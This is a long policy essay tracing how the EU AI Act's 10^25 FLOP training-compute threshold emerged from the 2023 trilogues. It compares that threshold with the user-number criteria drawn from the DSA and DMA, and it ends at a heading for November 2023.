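# The 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU AI Act: its origins and the criteria it competed with

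## Training compute, trilogues and the need for a second tier

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many tasks) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the provider may contest this. Providers of models in this upper tier have the heaviest duties that the Act places on model providers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists these duties as notifying the European Commission, running model evaluations, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

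None of the texts that the EU's institutions brought to negotiations in June 2023 contained an upper tier for AI models. The Commission's draft contained almost nothing on models, the Council's covered them only through their risky uses, and Parliament's imposed the same basic duties on all of them. Negotiators added the upper tier and its compute threshold during about six months of closed talks.

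### How a trilogue works

An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide on their own amendments, and both must then approve the same text. A trilogue is the closed negotiation in which small teams from the three institutions try to agree on that text. The co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The Council presidency, which passes to another member state every six months, negotiates for the governments. Spain held it in the second half of 2023. The Commission has no vote on the outcome, but in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) credits both the Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding the eventual compromise on models.

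A presidency needs a mandate from the Permanent Representatives Committee, the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and goes back to them whenever it wants more room to compromise. The Spanish presidency did so in a note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which listed topics for the fifth trilogue on 6 December, attached compromise wording and asked the governments how far they could move. One dispute was over whether the Commission would later fill in or update the law through implementing acts, which give the member states more say, or through delegated acts, which Parliament preferred. The presidency wrote that it intended to insist on implementing acts, but in the same paragraph asked in which of six cases the governments could do without them.

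Notes like this one are marked LIMITE, the Council's label for restricted documents. When Kutterer analysed the deal in January 2024, no official text had been published, so the analysis relied on a leaked compromise proposal of 7 December. Much of what outsiders know about the origin of the 10^25 figure comes from such documents.

A political agreement in a trilogue is provisional. According to Kutterer, technical work was to continue after the December deal until 9 February 2024, the ambassadors would then adopt the text, and Parliament had until 25 April, its last session before the European elections, to approve it. Lawmakers had the elections in mind from the beginning. In May 2023, the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported that they hoped to finish by the end of that year.

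### What the three institutions brought

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned some applications outright, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, which the Commission estimated would make up 5 to 15 per cent of applications, and required transparency in certain others. The duties fell on the company that put the finished system on the market. Suppliers further up the chain, including those who sold pre-trained models, appeared in a recital (an explanatory paragraph without binding force of its own), which said that they should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies with duties. Kutterer's explanation is that the Commission had narrow models in mind, such as classifiers for images or text, and assumed that a system's maker could get the information it needed from its supplier.

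General-purpose models fit that scheme badly, because their developers cannot list the uses in advance. The Council took three presidencies to work out a response. The Slovenian presidency explicitly left general-purpose AI out in November 2021, and the French presidency added a separate title for it in 2022. The position that governments adopted under the Czech presidency, on 6 December 2022, kept a softer version of the French idea. It would extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk uses, with the details left to a later Commission implementing act. As Kutterer points out, this left a large gap, because a provider could escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use. The timing was also unlucky, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before.

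Parliament was slower and had all of spring 2023 to react. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. The National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) noted that the vote allowed the trilogues to begin, since the Council already had its mandate from December 2022.

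Parliament's answer was to regulate the model itself. Its text used the term "foundation model", which Inside Privacy quotes from the committee draft as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Article 28b of the amendments that the European Parliament adopted put a long list of duties on the provider of any such model:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for instance with the help of independent experts;
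- use only datasets under appropriate governance;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
- reduce energy use and waste, once standards for this existed;
- write technical documentation for the companies that build on the model, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models had further duties, among them a public summary of the copyrighted training data. Open-source release gave no exemption.

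Article 28b had no size criterion, so a university group that released a modest open model would have had the same basic obligations as OpenAI or Google. This made the obligations hard to calibrate, because duties strict enough for the most capable models would be too heavy for small developers, though one could defend the approach on the ground that small models also go wrong. In *RCG Position Paper*, a set of recommendations to the negotiators from the science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, Bas (2023) argued that tiers would give smaller providers relief, and that a scope of only "a handful of providers" could justify harder obligations than Parliament had proposed. The group wanted strict rules, so it had a clear interest in the second argument. Still, tiers offered something to each camp, and in October 2023 the Spanish presidency proposed a version with three.

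### The "large training run" in Parliament's text

Parliament's text already contained the beginnings of a criterion for separating the tiers. Article 56b listed the tasks of Parliament's proposed AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Under point (r), the Office was to issue and periodically update guidelines on the thresholds at which training a foundation model counts as a "large training run". It was also to record and monitor the large training runs it knew of, and to report annually on the development, proliferation and use of foundation models.

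Parliament's provision set out a monitoring task and named no figure or unit, so "large" could have been measured in operations, money or weeks. Passing the threshold would have changed nothing for a provider, because the duties in Article 28b applied on either side of it.

A second provision, Annex VIII, Section C, would have supplied the data. It listed what a provider had to file when registering a foundation model, and point 7 covered the training resources, "including computing power required, training time", and other information on the model's size and power. If computing power is read as a rate, multiplying it by training time gives the total computation, although the drafters did not spell this out. In October 2023, Bas connected the two provisions, writing that the filings could support a classification by compute and that the guidelines under point (r) would become "especially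 relevant" if thresholds had regulatory implications. The final Article 51(2) differs from Article 56b(r) mainly in giving the threshold a legal consequence, and also in specifying a unit and a number.

### Counting operations

Computers store most non-whole numbers as floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The presidency's November draft defined the term somewhat more broadly, as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving such numbers, and the final Act kept that wording. Taken literally, this definition would also count storing a value, but in practice developers count the arithmetic.

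Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with hardware speed, which manufacturers quote in operations per second (FLOP/s), but the two are related as distance is to speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training in the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second at a certain precision, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives an upper limit on the compute of a week-long run, since chips in real runs never work at full speed throughout.

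The plural "FLOPs", meaning a number of operations, is easily confused with "FLOPS", the established abbreviation for operations per second. An undated forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, proposed dropping the plural for this reason. Commenters there examined a remark that had used "flops" in both senses when comparing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the human brain. One of them pointed out that the fastest supercomputer managed about 10^18 operations per second, so the 10^23 quoted for GPT-3 could only be a total. Similarly, a machine running at 10^25 operations per second would be ten million times faster than that supercomputer.

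The confusion reached commentary on the Act as well. Kutterer's main text correctly describes the threshold as a cumulative amount of compute, but a footnote to the same sentence defines FLOPs as "Floating-Point Operations Per Second" and as a measure of a computer's processing speed. The next footnote then argues that FLOPs will become a less precise measure as hardware improves. For a speed rating this might be a fair worry. For a total it mostly misses, because a faster chip finishes the same training run sooner without changing the count. (Better hardware does make a given total cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed line, but that is another problem.)

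For a language model there is a simple way to estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, which adds four. The rule assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, so for models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, N must be the number of active parameters.

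GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about one thirty-second of 10^25. To bring the same model up to the threshold, OpenAI would have had to train it on

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.75 × 10^11) ≈ 9.5 × 10^12 tokens,

or 9.5 trillion. With twice the parameters it would need half the tokens, about 4.8 trillion, and a model of 70 billion parameters would need almost 24 trillion. So the threshold fixes a product, and a fairly small model can cross it after enough training. In hardware terms, GPT-3's total corresponds to roughly 1,700 A100 chips running flat out for a week, and 10^25 to about 53,000. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^25 run at around $7 million in 2024, on what they call an optimistic assumption about chip rental, and leaving out staff and any computing beyond the main run.

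The formula covers the main training run, called pre-training. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning, which adapts the model afterwards, usually added about 1 per cent to the compute. The largest increase they knew of was 14 per cent, excluding a small robotics model.

### Why people expected compute to track capability

The case in 2023 for using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rested on scaling laws, which researchers had found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute goes up, a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting held-out data, goes down along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Lower loss tended to go with better results on practical tasks. Bas could therefore tell the negotiators, citing work from that year, that there was "a strong correlation" between training compute and a model's performance, and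 that compute was easy to measure and monitor. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its dataset, which is valuable to a regulator who wants to know about a powerful model before its release.

Scaling laws, however, are observations about past models, and they predict loss much better than they predict any particular skill. Bas conceded that performance on many individual tasks is harder to relate to scale, and that on some it falls as compute rises. Bas also acknowledged that narrow systems needing little compute, such as models for drug discovery, can carry significant risks, and wanted other benchmarks alongside compute from the start. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, describe the reasoning as a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is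 imperfect, and they conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", good enough for a first filter.

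## October 2023: the Spanish presidency proposes three tiers

The Spanish presidency proposed compute as a first filter of this kind on 17 October 2023, in a restricted note to the member states' ambassadors (Council of the European Union document 13921/23). A trilogue with Parliament was due a week later, and the presidency needed a compromise between Parliament's duties for all foundation models and the Council's rules for general-purpose systems in high-risk uses. It suggested three tiers. Providers of any foundation model would have some transparency duties. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would have more, as would providers of general-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users. The presidency wanted to identify the "very capable" models mainly by training compute.

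The three-tier proposal was an early sketch. The presidency hoped to settle some topics at the trilogue itself, such as the classification of high-risk systems, but it listed foundation models among those that needed only "high-level political guidance". It sent the ambassadors six pages of "potential landing zones" for these models, without draft articles. It asked for early feedback, hoped to reach a common understanding with Parliament on 24 October, and planned to request a revised mandate before the trilogue of 6 December, once officials had drafted a text. The governments had therefore not approved the tiers when the talks began. In its summary record, the Council of the European Union (2023) noted that the ambassadors had prepared the trilogue using this document, but did not record their views on it.

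### Earlier ideas for tiers

EU lawmakers had been discussing layers of regulation since the spring, but at first the layers were divided by subject matter, not by how powerful a model was. The Express Tribune's *EU lawmakers to have tiered approach to regulate generative AI* covered a plan that the co-rapporteur Tudorache had outlined to the news site TechCrunch. One layer dealt with responsibilities along the value chain and another with guardrails for foundation models.

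*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, made a case for treating models differently. It argued that not every obligation needed to apply in full to every provider, large or small, because uniform duties might hold back innovation and strengthen companies that were already well ahead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

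In its recommendations to the negotiators of 11 September, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Microsoft complained that Parliament's "one-size-fits-all approach" would put up barriers for open-source developers, and it asked for lighter duties on models without commercial deployment. It said it had already promised independent experts access to its "new and highly capable" models, but thought it disproportionate to require outside experts in the development of all foundation models. A month later, the presidency proposed much the same division, with outside testing for the strongest models and internal testing for the rest. It may not have taken the idea from Microsoft, since others were asking for similar things.

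The proposal from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), the organisation for which Bas wrote, came closest to the eventual scheme. RCG asked for a subset of "frontier models", initially defined by compute thresholds that the AI Office would issue, with stringent duties for these models even if they were open source.

By 6 October, negotiators from the Commission, Parliament and the member states had backed a plan to put extra constraints on the biggest AI systems, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023). The agreement was preliminary and did not yet exist as a written draft. The negotiators wanted to address concerns about powerful language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. Bloomberg compared the plan to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms,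 which reserves its strictest controls for the largest companies.

The presidency credited nobody with the idea in its note. Besides Kutterer's account, two details suggest that it came from the Commission. The presidency borrowed a mechanism from the DSA, under which the Commission supervises the largest platforms, and it wanted the new supervisor to sit inside the Commission. But these details are circumstantial, and the presidency could have copied from the DSA without prompting.

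### All foundation models

The presidency suggested defining a foundation model as one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". Implementing acts would later set benchmarks for the tasks and for competence, so even the scheme's overall scope depended on measurements that did not exist yet.

Before putting such a model on the market, its provider would have to document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming, in which the provider's own testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. The provider would also have to evaluate the model with standardised tools and record the results. After release, it would have to give information and documentation to companies building on the model and let them test it. Authorities could request the documentation if they received an alert.

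EU copyright law lets rightholders opt out of having their works mined for training data, and providers would have to show that they had taken adequate measures to respect those opt-outs. They would also have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

These obligations were lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b. The presidency proposed no general duty for providers of ordinary foundation models to identify and reduce risks to health, fundamental rights or democracy, and it left out Parliament's requirements on energy use, quality management and registration. On copyright, however, it went further than Parliament, which had asked only providers of generative models for a summary of training data.

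Some smaller developers still found these duties unclear. In a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and three companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha, objected that the presidency's description did not make clear how to carry them out in practice. They also worried about business secrets. The complaint about clarity is reasonable for a text meant to become law, but less so for one that the presidency had openly presented as a basis for drafting.

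### Very capable foundation models

The presidency's next tier covered very capable models, which it described as models that surpass the current state of the art and that people may not yet fully understand. It explained that researchers had no tools for predicting or measuring such capabilities and had turned to proxies such as the number of FLOP used in training. The European AI Forum summarised this as an admission that there was "no widely accepted definition" of very capable models. That summary is fair enough, but what the presidency admitted was a lack of measuring tools. It did offer a definition, though a regulator could not apply it directly.

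The Council of the European Union note contains no FLOP figure. The presidency proposed to derive one from the compute expected for the best-performing models of 2024 and 2025, so that the threshold would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force. It didn't say whose expectations would count, or whether the first number would appear in the Act itself or in a later measure. For revisions, it proposed that implementing acts set out methods for measuring capabilities and that the threshold then change in line with those methods, after consultation with experts and stakeholders. The presidency also acknowledged that the compute proxy came from very recent research and from calculations on large language models alone.

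Taken literally, the definition excluded GPT-4, which most people in October 2023 would have called the state of the art, because a model cannot exceed a standard that it sets itself. Yet models like GPT-4 were the reason for the plan, if Bloomberg's sources were right. The presidency probably had in mind the models that would exist once the law took effect, which would also explain the forward-looking threshold. The final Act avoids this problem because a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

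The legal mechanism, on the other hand, was already close to the final one:

- a model that reached the threshold would be presumed very capable, and its provider would have to notify the AI Office;
- in that notification the provider could try to show that the model was not very capable after all;
- the Office could, exceptionally, treat a model below the threshold as very capable, notably after an investigation prompted by a warning from scientists.

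The presidency suggested that regulators could also use the amount of training data or the number of high-risk applications built on the model. Authorities could count those applications if companies had to name the underlying model when they registered a high-risk system. Google and the European AI Forum rejected compute as a guide to risk.

Providers of very capable models would have all the basic duties plus several more. Before release, and again if they retrained the model, they would have to arrange regular red-teaming by outside testers vetted by the Office and send the Office the results. They would also need a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including "systemic" ones. The presidency's examples of systemic risk were danger to life or public health at large and harm to democratic processes through massive disinformation. After release, the Office would organise regular compliance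 checks by independent auditors or researchers. The presidency described these checks as covering the transparency duties and did not say whether the auditors would also judge how well a provider had dealt with its risks.

The presidency acknowledged that understanding of these risks was still developing. It therefore wanted the Office to convene the providers to discuss good practice and draw up a voluntary code of conduct, which the Commission would endorse. Providers would have had a binding duty to manage systemic risk, but much of the detail would have been left to a code they helped write.

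External red-teaming was the most burdensome new requirement for the large companies, and Google opposed making it mandatory across the board. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a position paper from the same month, argued that the field had no settled standards for how much access testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for, or how they should disclose their findings. Qualified testers were scarce, and the same people might see the secrets of several competitors. Google preferred to disclose its testing methods but not the results. The company had an obvious interest here, and vetting by the Office partly addressed the question of who could be trusted with access. But the lack of standards was a real problem, and the presidency had given the Office the job of developing best practices for red-teaming.

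The European AI Forum accepted most of these heavier duties but wanted them to depend on whether a model was open. Under its counter-proposal, a provider that published its model, a guide to responsible use and documentation relevant to the model's risks would have only the basic obligations. Providers of closed models would face external red-teaming, risk mitigation and audits, regardless of compute. This would have applied the heavier duties to small closed models that posed little danger and exempted very powerful open ones.

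### General-purpose systems used at scale

The remaining tier applied to general-purpose AI systems rather than models. Such a system is a product built around a model, as ChatGPT is built around one of OpenAI's GPT models. The presidency reasoned that wide adoption could bring higher risks of its own, so it proposed provisional thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

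Providers above either threshold would have to meet the same requirements for external red-teaming and a risk assessment and mitigation system as providers of very capable models. They could ask for an exemption by showing that their system did not pose the specific risks that come with wide adoption. The presidency also considered extending the requirements to smaller systems whose risks could not be addressed at the level of the underlying model.

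A company that trained a very capable model and ran a popular chatbot on it might therefore have had to organise external red-teaming twice, once for the model and once for the chatbot. The presidency saw the overlap and wrote that the relation between risk mitigation for models and for systems needed "further consideration". Google asked the negotiators to drop this tier, partly because of the overlap and partly because, in its view, nobody had identified a specific risk for the tier to address. Google was right about the overlap. On the second point, the presidency had named wide adoption as the source of concern, but it said little about what harm this would cause.

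Outside the three tiers, the presidency kept the Council's concern with high-risk uses and tried to close the gap in the Council's 2022 position. Every provider of a general-purpose system would have to state whether customers could use it for high-risk purposes. A provider that allowed such uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each one. A provider that prohibited them would have to take measures to detect and prevent them, in addition to banning them in its terms of use.

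### An AI Office inside the Commission

The presidency wanted the AI Office to supervise foundation models and large-scale general-purpose systems at EU level, because expertise on them was scarce and worth concentrating. National authorities would continue to supervise AI systems in general. Parliament had wanted the Office to be independent, but the presidency wanted to host it administratively within the Commission, where it could draw on existing staff and structures. The Office would still present itself as a separate organisation.

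Under the proposal, the Office could demand documentation, organise compliance checks, investigate after an alert and order corrective action, including suspension of a model as a last resort. It would also keep a register of vetted red-testers. The presidency modelled this arrangement on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must treat as a priority. To pay for extra staff, the presidency suggested levies on very capable models and on general-purpose systems used at scale.

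Google welcomed an Office that would make enforcement consistent, but warned against dividing the work between it and at least 27 national authorities. The presidency divided the work fairly clearly for models, but less clearly for general-purpose systems, which the Office would oversee if they had enough users and national authorities would oversee otherwise.

A Bloomberg report made the tiers public on 18 October, and InCyber's *AI Act towards three-tiered generative AI regulation* summarised it. The presidency had proposed duties for providers that the Office could enforce, with no licensing requirement. InCyber nevertheless described the basic transparency duties as conditions for authorisation in the EU.

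### The trilogue of 24 October

One of the co-rapporteurs told Fleming-Jones, for *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (2023), that foundation models and governance were two of the three main obstacles left. Euronews called these talks the fifth trilogue, while the presidency counted them as the fourth. The day before the talks, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) said in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) that it was alarmed that the institutions might adopt "a weak and unclear approach".

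By accepting tiers, Parliament would give up its uniform duties for all foundation models. It would keep binding rules on models, which the Council's 2022 position had not contained, and a central supervisor for them. The Council would keep its approach to high-risk uses. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) pointed out that the heaviest duties would fall mainly on the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. This should have made the scheme easier to accept for governments with young AI companies of their own. The bargain was arguably uneven, since most models would escape most of what Parliament had voted for. *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, similarly judged that the presidency's next draft leaned towards the Council.

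Negotiators met on the evening of 24 October and made progress on foundation models but left the final deal for 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), citing a report by the news site Euractiv, said they had agreed on how to classify high-risk applications and had developed "general guidance" on the more powerful foundation models. In November, DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) recalled that the two sides had seemed close to agreeing on the tiers, and Kohn and van Neerven also wrote that an agreement had seemed close.

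Other accounts were more cautious. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* quoted a statement that the parties "have started to converge on a common vision", but listed the regulation of foundation models among the issues still to be agreed. Two days after the meeting, Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted that the negotiators had not yet defined the criteria for a "high impact" foundation model, a term that was already replacing "very capable". Parliament's representatives opposed financing the AI Office through a fee.

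These accounts are consistent if the agreement covered little beyond the principle of tiers. The negotiators accepted that some models should carry heavier duties but had not settled how to identify those models. The presidency also had to turn its outline into legal text and get the governments to approve it, with six weeks left before the next trilogue.

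## User numbers as a trigger

User numbers measure how far a model spreads after its release, unlike training compute, which measures what goes into it beforehand. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency wanted to use compute for "very capable" foundation models and user numbers for general-purpose AI systems. By 7 December, only compute could still put a model in the upper tier automatically, and a large number of users had become one of several factors for the Commission to consider in individual cases.

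The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October confirms the two figures, 10,000 registered business users and 45 million registered end users. Both are in square brackets, which in a draft usually means that a number is not yet settled. The presidency added that "business users" meant developers, so a freelance programmer with an account might have counted as a business user. It left the counting method to a later implementing act.

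### Where the figures came from

The figure of 45 million is best known from the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines that average at least that many monthly active users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes this approach as quantitative and based on reach. The figure is about 10 per cent of the EU's population, and the Commission can adjust it if the population changes enough.

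The figure of 10,000 comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The company must also meet a turnover or market value threshold, and the service must have had this many users in each of the last three financial years.

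The presidency cited neither law for its figures, but they match the DMA's two figures too closely to be a coincidence. Kutterer also found elements of both laws in the December deal. For example, a provider's right to contest its classification resembles a procedure in the DMA, whereas a platform that disputes its designation under the DSA has to go to court.

The presidency made the test much easier to meet by requiring either figure, where the DMA requires both, and by setting no minimum period. It also counted registered users, while the platform laws count active ones. Registrations include people who tried a chatbot once and never came back, and leave out anyone who uses a service without an account.

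The 10,000 figure also changed meaning. In the DMA, business users are companies that reach customers through a platform, so a large number of them is evidence of market power. In the presidency's proposal, they were developers who build on an AI system, and their number was meant to indicate risk. The same figure may be sensible for that purpose too, but the presidency gave no argument for it.

### The case for counting users

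The main argument for counting users is that the same fault does more harm in a popular product than in an obscure one. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each month. This would happen about once every two months with 50,000 users and about 450 times a month with 45 million, although the training compute is the same.

Kutterer points to a study of Russian disinformation, published by the Commission in 2023, that developed this idea for online platforms. The study based the severity of a risk on how dangerous the content was in its context and how many people saw it, so more dangerous content could reach a systemic level with a smaller audience. Kutterer warns that the method doesn't transfer directly to AI models, because their output isn't public the way a platform post is. The study also supports user numbers only in combination with some measure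 of danger, and the presidency's third tier had no such measure, except that a provider could ask for an exemption.

A user-number trigger might also catch models that a compute threshold misses. Hacker and colleagues argue that less advanced models can cause systemic harm too, and give the example of ordinary image models that people use to make fake nude pictures. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss how a model's biases become a systemic risk when many people use it. A slight bias in how a model assesses job applicants matters much more if thousands of employers rely on it.

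Hacker and colleagues distinguish the "horizontal" spread of risks among a platform's users from the "vertical" spread of a model into the products that others build with it, which is a reason to count businesses separately from people. The number of end users is a natural measure of horizontal spread, and the number of developers is at least a rough measure of vertical spread, since each developer may have many customers.

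Regulators also had some experience with user counts. The DSA requires platforms to publish their numbers every six months, and in April 2023 the Commission used such numbers to designate its first 19 very large platforms and search engines. The counts led to disputes, however. Kutterer mentions a lawsuit by Zalando, an online fashion retailer, which argued that only shoppers who had seen other sellers' goods on its site should count. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not separate those shoppers from the rest of its more than 83 million users.

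### Google's objections

Google rejected user numbers as a trigger in its October 2023 position paper. It accepted that known harms might become more likely as more people use a system, but argued that the real source of danger is a harmful capability, which a model has or lacks before anyone uses it. The European AI Forum also left user numbers out of its counter-proposal, but said little about why.

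Google pointed out that a company can estimate compute before release but knows its user numbers only afterwards. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). A company growing that fast could pass the user threshold before it had arranged any external testing. A late trigger does less damage for risks that depend on wide use, however, because these grow with the number of users. The delay would be a serious defect if user numbers had to identify models that are dangerous from the first day, but the presidency had chosen compute for that purpose.

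Google's complaint that user numbers change over time is weaker. The DSA deals with this by using averages, and the DMA by using figures from three financial years. The presidency had adopted neither method, but the implementing act could have included one.

The objection that a model with few users can still be dangerous is harder to answer. Google gave the example of a model whose few users are decision-makers in critical sectors. It added that people with malicious intent will look for a suitable tool whether or not it is popular, and that millions of people might use a model only for trivial tasks. The presidency had partly anticipated this objection by considering extending the duties to risky systems below the thresholds. It had also suggested counting the high-risk applications that companies build on a model, which comes closer to measuring how much depends on the model. Google called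 that measure imprecise too and warned that it would put model providers under two regimes with two regulators, and the final Act does not use it.

Google's remaining objection was that nobody knows how to count the users of a model that runs inside many applications, some of them operated by other companies. This objection was only partly relevant in October, because the presidency wanted to count the users of a system rather than a model. The presidency thought the calculation was "straight-forward" for systems available through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the provider's servers. It admitted that somebody still had to develop a method for systems that customers obtain as a "library", presumably software that they run themselves.

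### One model, three ways to reach it

A hypothetical company trains one model and offers it in three ways. The numbers are invented, and all the users are in the EU.

- The company's own chatbot has 30 million registered users.
- Its API has 8,000 registered developers. Three of them run consumer apps with 20 million users each, and another is a cloud company that resells access to 5,000 businesses.
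- The company also publishes the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters. People have downloaded them 400,000 times without registering.

On a simple reading of the October proposal, this company would have stayed out of the third tier. Its chatbot is 15 million users short of one threshold, its API is 2,000 developers short of the other, and the downloads add no registered users.

The number of people who use the model could still be far above 45 million. The chatbot and the three apps have 30 + (3 × 20) = 90 million accounts between them. That is 90 million people if nobody has more than one account, but only 30 million if everyone who uses the apps also uses the chatbot. The company cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, because it receives requests from the apps and normally doesn't know who sent them. The number of businesses is also uncertain, at 8,000 if the cloud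 company counts as a single customer and up to 13,000 if its own customers count as well.

Download counts are the hardest measure to interpret. A test server that fetches the weights every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads them once may use the model to serve millions of customers. Other developers can also publish modified versions under new names, and it is unclear whether the original company should count the users of those versions.

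User counts can also exaggerate a model's reach. If 2,000 students opened free API accounts for a programming course, a company with 8,000 developers would reach 10,000, but the model's effect on society would hardly change.

### From a trigger to a factor

In its draft of 28 November, the Council presidency dropped the tier for widely used systems and applied a user count to models instead. A model would have belonged to the upper tier if it had high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach". The draft presumed such an impact once a provider had made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The provider would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could have argued that its model posed no systemic risk. The draft contained no figure for end users.

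This change made Google's point about counting more relevant, because the rule now depended on a model's users. The rule also fitted badly with the draft's definitions, which described systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A popular but mediocre model could have entered the upper tier because of its user numbers, and its provider would have had to assess risks from capabilities the model did not have.

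The compromise text of 7 December that Kutterer analysed no longer made reach a separate ground for classification, and it moved the 10,000 figure to the criteria that the Commission may consider for individual models. Kutterer does not explain the move. One possible reason is that a successful API can easily reach 10,000 developers, so the rule might have covered many models that nobody regarded as especially dangerous.

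The final Act keeps this arrangement. Under Article 51(1), which Prighter's *Chapter 5* reproduces, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In making that decision, the Commission must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, two of which concern users. Point (f) is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. The Commission must presume that it does if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, with no threshold.

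The presumption for business users has a much weaker effect than the one for compute. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is enough to put it in the upper tier, even if it has no users. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and has the heavier duties unless it successfully contests the classification. When a model reaches 10,000 business users in the EU, the provider has nothing to notify and no new duties. The presumption matters only if the Commission considers designating the model, and even then it settles only one of seven criteria. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore have 50,000 business users and remain in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it.

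Part of the November rule survives in the same recital, which states that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But recitals are not binding, and Article 51 contains no such separate ground.

It is debatable whether the Commission could designate a model mainly because of its popularity. The Commission wrote in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. Article 51 supports this view, since it allows a decision based on equivalent capabilities "or an impact". However, Hacker and colleagues read the Act's definition of systemic risk as requiring high-impact capabilities, a limit they regret. If they are right, a widely used model of ordinary ability would be difficult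 to designate.

The Commission would also need a way to measure reach. Röttger and colleagues proposed a method, and on 14 October 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed their report among several that it expected to inform its work on the AI Act. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the report treats reach as the number of people who use a model. The only numerical presumption in Annex XIII is based on 10,000 registered businesses, so even a reliable count of people would not show whether a model had met it.

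## November 2023: from "high-impact" models to "systemic risk"

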